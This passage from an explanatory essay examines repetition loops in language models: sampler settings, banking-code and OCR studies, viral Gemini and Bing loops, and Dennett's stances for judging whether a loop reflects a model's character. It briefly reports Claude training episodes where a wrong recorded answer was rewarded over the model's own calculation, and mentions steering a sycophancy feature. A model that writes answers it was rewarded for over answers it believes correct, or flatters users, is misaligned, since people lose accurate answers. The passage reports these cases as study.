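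The recommended temperature seems to have gone up for the newer Qwen3.6. In a Hugging Face post titled *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, the user PhilippeEiffel quotes the model card as recommending temperature 1.0 and a presence penalty of 1.5 for reasoning tasks in non-thinking mode, and points out that two sections of the card are inconsistent.

Google has since begun ignoring any temperature, top-p or top-k values that users set for Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and future models will return an error if users set them. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, setting a frequency or presence penalty already returns an error. Users of these models can no longer cause loops by lowering the temperature, but they also can't use a penalty to stop loops.

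Google also rejects requests that end with a partly written answer from the model, so outside researchers can't cut off an answer from one of these models just before a loop and have the model continue it, as Pipis and colleagues did with open models.

### Loops in a system that explains banking code

Wang, Zou and Min (2025), in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, studied a system that explains the source code of banking transactions. For each method (a named block of code), a language model lists the other methods it calls, describes its business rules and writes a flowchart in a text format called PlantUML. Each run covers 20 transactions. In 11 of 14 runs, the model fell into loops that continued to the token limit, and processing took 40 to 160 minutes instead of about 28. This figure counts runs, not individual outputs, and each run includes many calls to the model.

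The loops took a different form in each task. When describing the rules for releasing frozen accounts, the model started with plausible rules, then repeated the same six under new numbers. In the printed example, rules 17 to 22 repeat rules 11 to 16. In the flowcharts, the model kept writing "endif", the command that closes a condition. Several in a row can be correct because each open condition needs its own "endif", so this loop could start as a correct repetition.

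In the lists of method calls, the model repeated a single call, although the prompt asked for each call only once. The printed example has seven copies, a different call, three more copies, another different call, and then the loop that ran to the limit. Both different calls belong in the correct answer. The model thus left the loop twice under greedy decoding, which contradicts the paper's theoretical model, where a greedy decoder never escapes. Each copy changes the context, which can change the top-ranked token.

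Wang and colleagues tried three remedies, one of which was beam search with five candidates. It eliminated loops in all 20 runs that used early stopping, a setting that ends the search once five candidates are complete. Without early stopping, 6 of 10 runs still looped, compared with 17 of 22 under greedy decoding.

Wang and colleagues think a longer search can lead back to repetitive text. A simpler explanation is that a looping candidate doesn't finish, so a search that stops after five finished texts leaves it out. A strong loop loses almost no probability with each new token, so without early stopping it can stay among the candidates until the length limit. Beam search is unlikely to work this well everywhere, since it often looped in Holtzman and colleagues' experiment on open-ended text, which had no short correct answer.

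The other two remedies were a presence penalty of 1.2 and direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The rejected answers contained 2, 4, 8 or 16 copies of the same line. The table gives the share of test cases that looped.

| Task | No remedy | Presence penalty | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business rules | 13% and 30% in two rounds | 0% | 0% |
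| Method calls | 60% | not effective | 2% |
| Flowcharts | 45% | not effective | 0% |

The presence penalty may have failed on the last two tasks because it doesn't grow as a token repeats. DPO worked on all three tasks and took 15 to 18 GPU-hours for each. Training on rejected answers with only two copies left loop rates of 5% to 8%, while training on those with eight or more left rates of at most 2%. The test sets were small, with 25 to 30 cases each, and the 2% figure is puzzling because one loop in 25 cases would already be 4%.

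### The cost of loops in text recognition

Models can loop even when transcribing a scanned page, where they have little freedom about what to write. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained two models to transcribe documents, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese. They first trained several candidate models on correct transcriptions, then applied DPO with looping outputs as the rejected answers. DPO reduced the rate of degenerate outputs by up to 87.6%, depending on the model, and transcription quality stayed the same or improved.

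The final 7-billion-parameter model produced degenerate text in 0.40% of its outputs, and the 3-billion-parameter model in 0.20%. Elsewhere, smaller models have usually looped more than larger ones, but the difference between two such low rates could easily be chance.

Even rare loops can use a lot of compute, because each one runs to the token limit. Suppose an ordinary page takes 500 tokens and the limit is 10,000. If 5% of outputs loop, the system generates nearly twice as many tokens as it would without loops. If 0.4% loop, it generates about 8% more.

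A looping output also slows other users' requests. The key-value cache grows with every token, so a long loop takes up memory that could have served several ordinary pages. Cardoso and colleagues found that one degenerate request could nearly double the computing time and cost of a whole set of requests. That figure excludes detecting loops and rerunning the failed pages.

### Gemini's "I am a disgrace"

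People are more likely to see a state of mind in a loop of sentences about the speaker than in a repeated "endif". In the summer of 2025, users of Google's Gemini posted screenshots of coding sessions in which the output became self-critical. In the best-known example, after a long failure to fix a bug, Gemini generated statements that it was a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species, the planet and the universe, then repeated "I am a disgrace" more than 80 times.

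The text first repeated a template with a different ending each time, then became a verbatim loop, much like the reasoning loops Duan and colleagues studied.

Many readers described the output as self-loathing or a breakdown. Others guessed that Gemini had picked up the tone from programmers' complaints in its training data. Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, replied on X in August that this was an "annoying infinite looping bug" and that Google was working on a fix. A company spokesperson told the news site Ars Technica that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that Google had already released updates to address it.

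A looping bug would explain the repetition but not the self-criticism. The screenshots don't show the sampler settings, and Google didn't explain in its replies what started the loop. The figure of less than 1% is an upper limit and may include loops that contained no self-criticism.

### Bing's "I am" and "I am not"

In February 2023, shortly after Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine, a user posted a conversation in which the chatbot was asked whether it was sentient. The answer was that it thought so but could not prove it. The sentences that followed affirmed and denied the same things and grew shorter, until the output only repeated "I am" and "I am not" line after line.

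Some readers saw an existential crisis in the conversation. In a blog post that month about Bing's first week of public testing, Microsoft warned that Bing could become repetitive in chats of 15 or more questions, or respond in a tone the company had not intended. The post was about long chats in general, not this conversation. Two days after the post, Microsoft limited each chat to five turns.

That limit would shorten any repetition that builds up across a conversation, but it doesn't explain a loop within a single answer. The screenshot also doesn't show the sampler settings or Bing's hidden instructions, so nobody outside Microsoft could rerun the conversation under the same conditions.

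### Claude's "answer thrashing"

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a report released with the model, describes "answer thrashing" during training. The model would work out one answer, write a different one, notice the conflict and start again. In the example given, it repeatedly calculated that the answer to a math problem was 24 but kept writing 48. The tone of its output became agitated, and at one point the model suggested that a demon had possessed it.

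Anthropic knew part of the cause. The recorded answer to the problem was wrong, so training had rewarded the model for answering 48. The loop therefore came from a conflict between the model's calculation and the answer it had learned. Users could not have discovered this from the text alone.

In its assessment of the model's welfare, Anthropic discussed answer thrashing and said the reasoning seemed confused or distressed. Using sparse autoencoders, it also found that a feature the researchers associated with panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, but also in other long chains of reasoning that expressed no distress. Features related to self-criticism and frustration were active during thrashing but not in the most similar cases without expressed distress.

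These measurements give more information than a screenshot, but the text was already full of frustrated words, which may have activated the features.

### What incident reports leave out

People post outputs that are strange or funny, so a loop of self-reproach spreads much further than a repeated method call. A large service can also produce many loops even if they are extremely rare. If one answer in a million looped and a service gave a hundred million answers a day, users would see about a hundred loops daily. Readers can't work out how often loops occur from the posted examples, because they don't know how many answers went unposted.

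Reports from people who run their own models are often more informative, because these users can see their settings. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed*, one user describes endless repetition in almost every version of the model they tried. The model would finish a large file and then start over, which the user paraphrased as "Oh, actually, no, I don't like it". Sometimes it called the same tool with the same inputs dozens of times. The user began with the developer's recommended settings and ended with temperature 0.4 and a repetition penalty of 1.1, which seemed stable until the context reached about 30,000 tokens. The report suggests that the recommended settings don't always prevent loops, but the user doesn't say how many sessions looped under each setting.

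Even a complete record may not be enough to reproduce an incident. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the software component that computes attention and got different text for 39% to 55% of prompts. Correctness can change much less often. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that between 1.2% and 2.3% of results changed between right and wrong when researchers ran the same models twice under greedy decoding on 6,596 versions of math questions. If a loop depends on a close choice between two tokens near its start, a small numerical difference could prevent it in a second run.

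An incident report can establish that a model produced a certain text, but not whether self-critical loops are more common than loops of "endif", or whether an agitated tone makes a loop more likely to start. Answering either question would require a random sample of outputs, including unremarkable ones.

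## Whether a loop should be explained by the model's character

A reader who calls the "I am a disgrace" output a breakdown and an engineer who calls it a looping bug disagree about what kind of explanation the text needs, even if they agree on every word of it. Decades before today's chatbots, the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared such explanations by how well each predicts what a system will do next.

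### Three ways to predict a machine

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its moves. From the physical stance, the player would predict them from the machine's exact physical state and the laws of nature, which would work in principle but take far too much calculation. From the design stance, the player would follow the computer's program and assume every part works as designed. From the intentional stance, the player would treat the computer as a rational opponent, decide what information and goals it has, and look for the most sensible move.

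The intentional stance is the easiest to use against a good chess program, but it also assumes the most. Design-stance and intentional predictions both fail if a part breaks, but an intentional prediction also fails if the program is badly designed and misses the best move. Dennett argues that only the physical stance can predict a malfunction. His later essay *True Believers* (1981) gives the example of an alarm clock pumped full of liquid helium. Knowing what the clock is for no longer helps, and its behavior can be predicted only from physics.

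In most repetition loops, the chips work, the network computes the probabilities it learned, and greedy decoding picks the top token as intended, so the loop is not a malfunction in this sense. It is closer to what Dennett calls a design weakness, which can be predicted from the design stance but not from the intentional stance. Dennett writes that as people discover more lapses in a system's rationality, they eventually stop assuming that it is rational and predict from the design stance. The physical stance matters only for unusual loops, such as one that starts because a rounding difference swaps the ranking of two nearly tied tokens.

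Dennett takes the design stance towards living things as well as designed objects. A gardener takes it when expecting heavy pruning to produce denser foliage. The stance can therefore apply to a language model, even though nobody designed its learned distribution the way a programmer designs a chess program. For a language model, it covers the decoding rule, the learned probabilities and how repeated text changes them.

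Dennett considers the choice of stance practical. Someone playing against a computer, someone redesigning it and someone repairing it can each use a different stance without contradicting the others. A full account of the machinery therefore doesn't make a character explanation wrong. A character explanation fails if it predicts badly or predicts nothing we didn't already know.

Dennett illustrates the second problem with a lectern. Someone could claim that the lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but only because the speaker chose a belief and a desire that match what it already does. Explaining the 81st "I am a disgrace" by an obsession has the same fault if the only evidence of the obsession is the previous 80 repetitions.

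### The simulator, role-play and persona accounts

Unlike a chess computer, which plays one side of a game, a language model can write the words of many characters, so it isn't obvious whether beliefs and goals would belong to the model or to a character. *Simulators*, an essay published in 2022 under the name janus, compares the trained network to the laws of physics. The network is the simulator, and the people and things in the text are simulacra, which behave according to its rules. By this analogy, a character's failure doesn't show that the network lacks an ability, just as a student's failure in an exam doesn't show a fault in the laws of physics.

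On this view, a simulated agent can disappear when the scene changes, and some simulacra are not agents at all. The view therefore easily accommodates text that stops reading as anyone's speech, because the network continues text by the same rule whether or not the text contains a speaker.

The essay describes a simulation as repeated sampling from the learned distribution, but greedy decoding doesn't sample. As in the biased coin example, always taking the most likely outcome can produce a sequence that sampling would almost never produce. A loop produced by greedy decoding is therefore poor evidence about which characters the learned distribution contains.

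*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a role. A hidden opening text describes a helpful assistant, and the most plausible continuation is whatever such an assistant would say. The conversation then adds to that description or overrides it. The model keeps open a range of characters that fit the text so far, rather than committing to one at the start.

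Their simulator includes the sampling procedure and the user interface as well as the network, and has no beliefs or goals of its own. By this definition, switching from plain sampling to greedy decoding changes the simulator even though the weights stay the same. The definition also suggests how role-play could account for a loop. After fifty copies of a line, the character that best fits the conversation may be one who repeats it. Role-play could therefore describe almost any loop, but it is a weak explanation because the repetition is the only evidence for the role.

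Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest in *The Persona Selection Model* that a network first learns to simulate many personas from its training text, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the chatbot behaves. They think it is reasonable to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as readers do with a character in a story, but riskier to attribute them to the network.

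Marks and colleagues also discuss output that no ordinary person would write. Suppose a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong, may not know any better, or may be using the numbers for something else, such as a coded message. Only the last case would count against their persona account. They attribute mistakes like claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 to limits or bugs in the network, which distort its portrayal of the Assistant. The same reasoning would place the cause of a loop in the network. The loop would be compatible with the persona account, but the Assistant's traits would not explain it.

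An example from Marks and colleagues shows that repetition can also be in character. When a user asks a chatbot to repeat a word such as "company" many times, the output can eventually turn into text that resembles the training data. They interpret this change as the Assistant persona breaking down. A helpful assistant would have kept repeating the word, so the breakdown comes when the repetition stops.

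### The case against a character explanation

Evidence from GPT-2 Large suggests that loops don't come from a model's character. Changing only the decoding rule raised the share of looping outputs from 0.22% to almost three quarters. If a stubborn or anxious character caused those loops, that character would have to change with the decoding rule, which is a setting outside the network.

Models without an assistant character also loop. GPT-2's stories may still contain characters of some kind, so the small networks trained on map walks are a clearer example. They output only labels for places on the map, and under greedy decoding they alternated between the same two places.

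When a string of random tokens is repeated in the context, a language model gives it a higher probability with each copy, although the string expresses no thought that a speaker could be fixated on. Switching off three neurons in one of the Gemma models removed most of its loops.

Pipis and colleagues trace one cause of loops to the way a model spreads probability over hard steps it can't tell apart. They call this cause "risk aversion", which suggests a cautious student who restates a known fact to avoid a difficult step, but their proof doesn't involve any attitude to risk. Dennett calls psychological terms in a theory a loan of intelligence, meaning that the theory must also explain the same behavior without them. The proof does this, and it holds for any learner trained in the usual way, with or without a character.

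If the model's character explains loops, changing the character should change how often loops start or how long they last when the decoding rule, the task and the rest of the preceding text stay the same. Researchers could test this by cutting off many outputs shortly before a loop, adding an instruction that describes the assistant as either calm or anxious, and counting the loops that follow. They would also need a neutral instruction of the same length, since any added text might disturb a loop.

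*ANIMASK* (2026) uses a similar design to study ordinary choices. It turned 40 books and scripts into simulated story worlds and had six models play the characters. At each of 3,846 decision points, it compared the character's action with what the model produced without the persona. In about three quarters of cases, the model's default was already acceptable for the persona. A study of loops would need the same comparison, because a loop that also occurs without the persona is not evidence that the persona caused it.

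A character explanation should also predict when a loop ends. If the assistant repeats "The Detail ... no" because it can't recall an episode title, supplying the title should end the repetition, even after many copies of the phrase. If the copies themselves sustain the loop, supplying the title should help less as the copies accumulate.

An explanation in terms of reasons should still hold when small details change. Dennett points out that a stockbroker who has decided to buy 500 General Motors shares could place the order with many different finger movements and tones of voice. Similarly, if an assistant keeps rejecting an answer because of a doubt, changing a word or two should not remove the doubt. But when Lee and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of each loop in a Llama model, the share of repetitive outputs fell by more than half. Many loops therefore depend on details that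 shouldn't matter if the model were repeating itself for a reason.

Semantic loops fit a character explanation better, because the wording changes while the same claim or mistake keeps coming back.

### Weak points in the case

A loop's dependence on the sampler does not by itself rule out explaining it by the model's character. A chatbot's ordinary choices also vary with sampling, so the same reasoning would rule out character explanations for nearly everything it writes. Shanahan and colleagues describe a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers.

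The two cases still differ. In the game, we can reasonably predict that the model will name an object that fits, whatever the sampling. With GPT-2, changing the sampler can replace a news story with one university's name repeated to the end, and no description of the narrator's aims predicts both outputs.

The edits to Gemma's weights are also weak evidence against explaining loops by character. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which strengthening an internal feature for sycophancy or sarcasm made the Assistant sycophantic or sarcastic. Since character traits also depend on the network's internals, removing a loop by editing weights doesn't show that the loop was unrelated to a trait. The random strings and the map walks are better evidence, but they show only that repetition can occur without a character, not that a character contributes nothing when there is one.

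Most reasoning models loop more on hard problems, as a reader who pictures the model as a struggling student would expect. Pipis and colleagues conjecture that for a model of any size, there may be problems hard enough to make it loop. But the same reader would not expect the two Phi-4 models to loop more on easy problems, often after solving them, or a higher temperature to remove most loops while the problem stays just as hard for the model. In the map task with some exploration, the network looped far less at temperature 1 than under greedy decoding but reached the goal in only about 72% of cases, while a perfect learner with the same token limit almost always reached it.

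Loops of repeated statements often follow an acknowledgment that an approach has failed. Duan and colleagues caution that their evidence comes mostly from precise arithmetic and recursive puzzles, and largely from the DeepSeek and Qwen model families. Even so, a person who has run out of ideas may well try the same thing again, so it is natural to describe these loops in terms of beliefs and goals.

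Explaining a loop by the model's character becomes less useful as the loop continues. Dennett observes that when a person does something unexpected, we first revise our view of what the person knows or wants, and only later question whether the person is being rational. This approach works for the start of Gemma's list of *The Wire* episodes, where a few failed attempts make sense if the model lacks a title and "wants" a complete list. By the fiftieth attempt, we would also have to assume that it hasn't noticed the other 49, although they are in the text it reads. Each new assumption explains repetition that has already happened, but none predicts the next attempt better than a count of the copies.

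Contradictions can have a similar explanation. When asked "Is 3 + 5 = 8?", Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered no, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues guess that the network had learned both that the Assistant is knowledgeable and that it answers no to simple questions of this kind. They compare the network to an actor with inconsistent stage directions. Claude's answer thrashing fits this comparison. The character seems torn because training had rewarded an answer that conflicted with the model's own calculation.

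Some looping outputs include remarks about the loop, as when Claude suggested that a demon had possessed it. People who are stuck often write about being stuck, so a network that predicts human text could produce such a remark without using it to guide what follows. The remark would be better evidence that someone is observing the loop from inside if it made the model more likely to leave the loop than an unrelated sentence of the same length would. This comparison is needed because any new sentence interrupts the repetition.

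### Whether the sampler is to blame

If a character doesn't cause loops, the model's probabilities still help explain them, because the sampler only picks from those probabilities. Under the same greedy decoding, OpenThinker-3 1.5B looped far more often than its teacher. When Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks to favor untried paths, greedy decoding no longer produced any loops. Some loops also survive ordinary sampling, including Gemma's lists at temperature 0.7. A higher temperature reduces looping without correcting the probabilities, which is why Pipis and colleagues call it a stopgap.

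Blaming only the sampler is therefore a design-stance explanation with half of the design left out.

### Entry, content and persistence

The best description of a loop depends on which part of it we want to predict.

The learned probabilities are the most precise guide to whether a model will enter a loop, because many loops begin where a few tokens have similar probabilities. But users of a commercial chatbot often can't see those probabilities, and they may predict loops better with an intentional description, such as "it doesn't know this episode title, so it will get stuck here." Dennett recommends the intentional stance for situations like this, where prediction from the design is impractical.

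A character might also make loops more likely to start. Reasoning models learn to restate and double-check, which gives them more chances to repeat themselves. A reader could call this habit a cautious character or a feature of the training text, and so far the two descriptions predict the same thing. Marks and colleagues mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. If panicked text also looped more, that would suggest that tone helps start loops, although a difficult situation could cause both the panic and the loop. In Liquid AI's counts, "the" started more loops than "Wait" did, which suggests that loops don't usually start with expressions of doubt.

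The model's character is most useful for explaining the content of a loop. Copying mechanisms promote whatever is already in the text, so they can't explain why one coding task ended in "endif" and another in self-reproach. Marks and colleagues note that some of Gemini's emotional responses seem to harm its performance, so its training probably didn't reward them directly. They think it's more likely that the network predicts how a human in the Assistant's position would feel after repeated failure. Shanahan and colleagues similarly trace Bing's existential statements to the direction of the conversation and to the novels, screenplays and other human writing in its training text.

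This also helps explain why Gemini's statements escalated from its profession to the universe, a rhetorical device that readers recognize. But many loops, such as DistilGPT2's repeated line breaks, don't need to be explained by the model's character.

A character explanation does worst at predicting whether a verbatim loop will persist. Suppose two people see a model write "I am a disgrace" ten times and must predict whether it will write at least 70 more copies. One considers only the model's character and might expect an apology, a request for help or another attempt at the bug. The other knows that each of the four words has a probability of 0.999 at temperature 1, with a single alternative at each step. The chance of 70 more copies is then 0.999^280, or about 76%. If the temperature rises to 1.5, the odds at each word fall from 999 to 1 to about 100 to 1, and the chance of 70 more copies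 falls to about 6%. The first person has no reason to change their prediction, because the model's character looks the same at both temperatures.

These numbers are invented, and they hold each probability constant, but the decoding experiments show the same kind of dependence on the sampler.

The comparison comes out differently for semantic loops. When one of the larger Gemma models rephrases a title it is unsure of for thousands of tokens, the formula for a verbatim loop can't predict the exact words of the next sentence. The description "It keeps trying to recall a title it doesn't know" still predicts what that sentence will be about, though not how long the attempts will last. It may be the best description available of the general course of the text.

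### What a loop implies about ordinary behavior

A loop doesn't show that intentional descriptions are wrong for the rest of a model's behavior. Dennett makes a similar point with a partly melted amplifier. No ordinary wiring diagram can describe it after the damage, but one described it correctly before. Similarly, in lapses such as self-deception, there may be no fact about exactly what a person believes, but intentional descriptions of people work well the rest of the time.

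*Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on personas, discusses the objection that language models behave too inconsistently for a coherent set of mental states to explain their behavior. Loops support this objection only to the extent that they are common, because Dennett's test is whether the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of a system's behavior. Google said the bug behind Gemini's self-criticism affected less than 1% of traffic. The smallest Qwen model distilled from R1, however, looped in 76% of its answers to contest problems under greedy decoding, so a prediction that it would work towards a solution and then stop would usually have been wrong. That prediction would be much more accurate for the same model at a higher temperature, so whether an intentional description suits a model depends partly on its settings.

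Successful prediction also doesn't settle whether a model has experiences. Dennett considers it much easier to decide whether a machine is an intentional system than whether it is conscious. Failed prediction doesn't settle the question either, so a loop is not evidence that a model lacks experiences, and a loop of distressed sentences is not enough to show that it has them.

Loops are a reason to be careful about treating consistency within one conversation as evidence of a character. Shanahan and colleagues base their account of role-play on a model's ability to "carry on in the same vein", and the planted copies showed that this ability also sustains repetition. A chatbot that stays gloomy throughout a long conversation may partly be copying the gloom already in the text. A trait that reappears in new conversations is better evidence, because they contain no earlier examples of it to copy.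 *Where is the Mind?* reserves the word "persona" for a role with a stable profile that observers can recognize again. The speaker of "I am a disgrace" would count as a persona only if it also appeared in other conversations, with different bugs and different wording.
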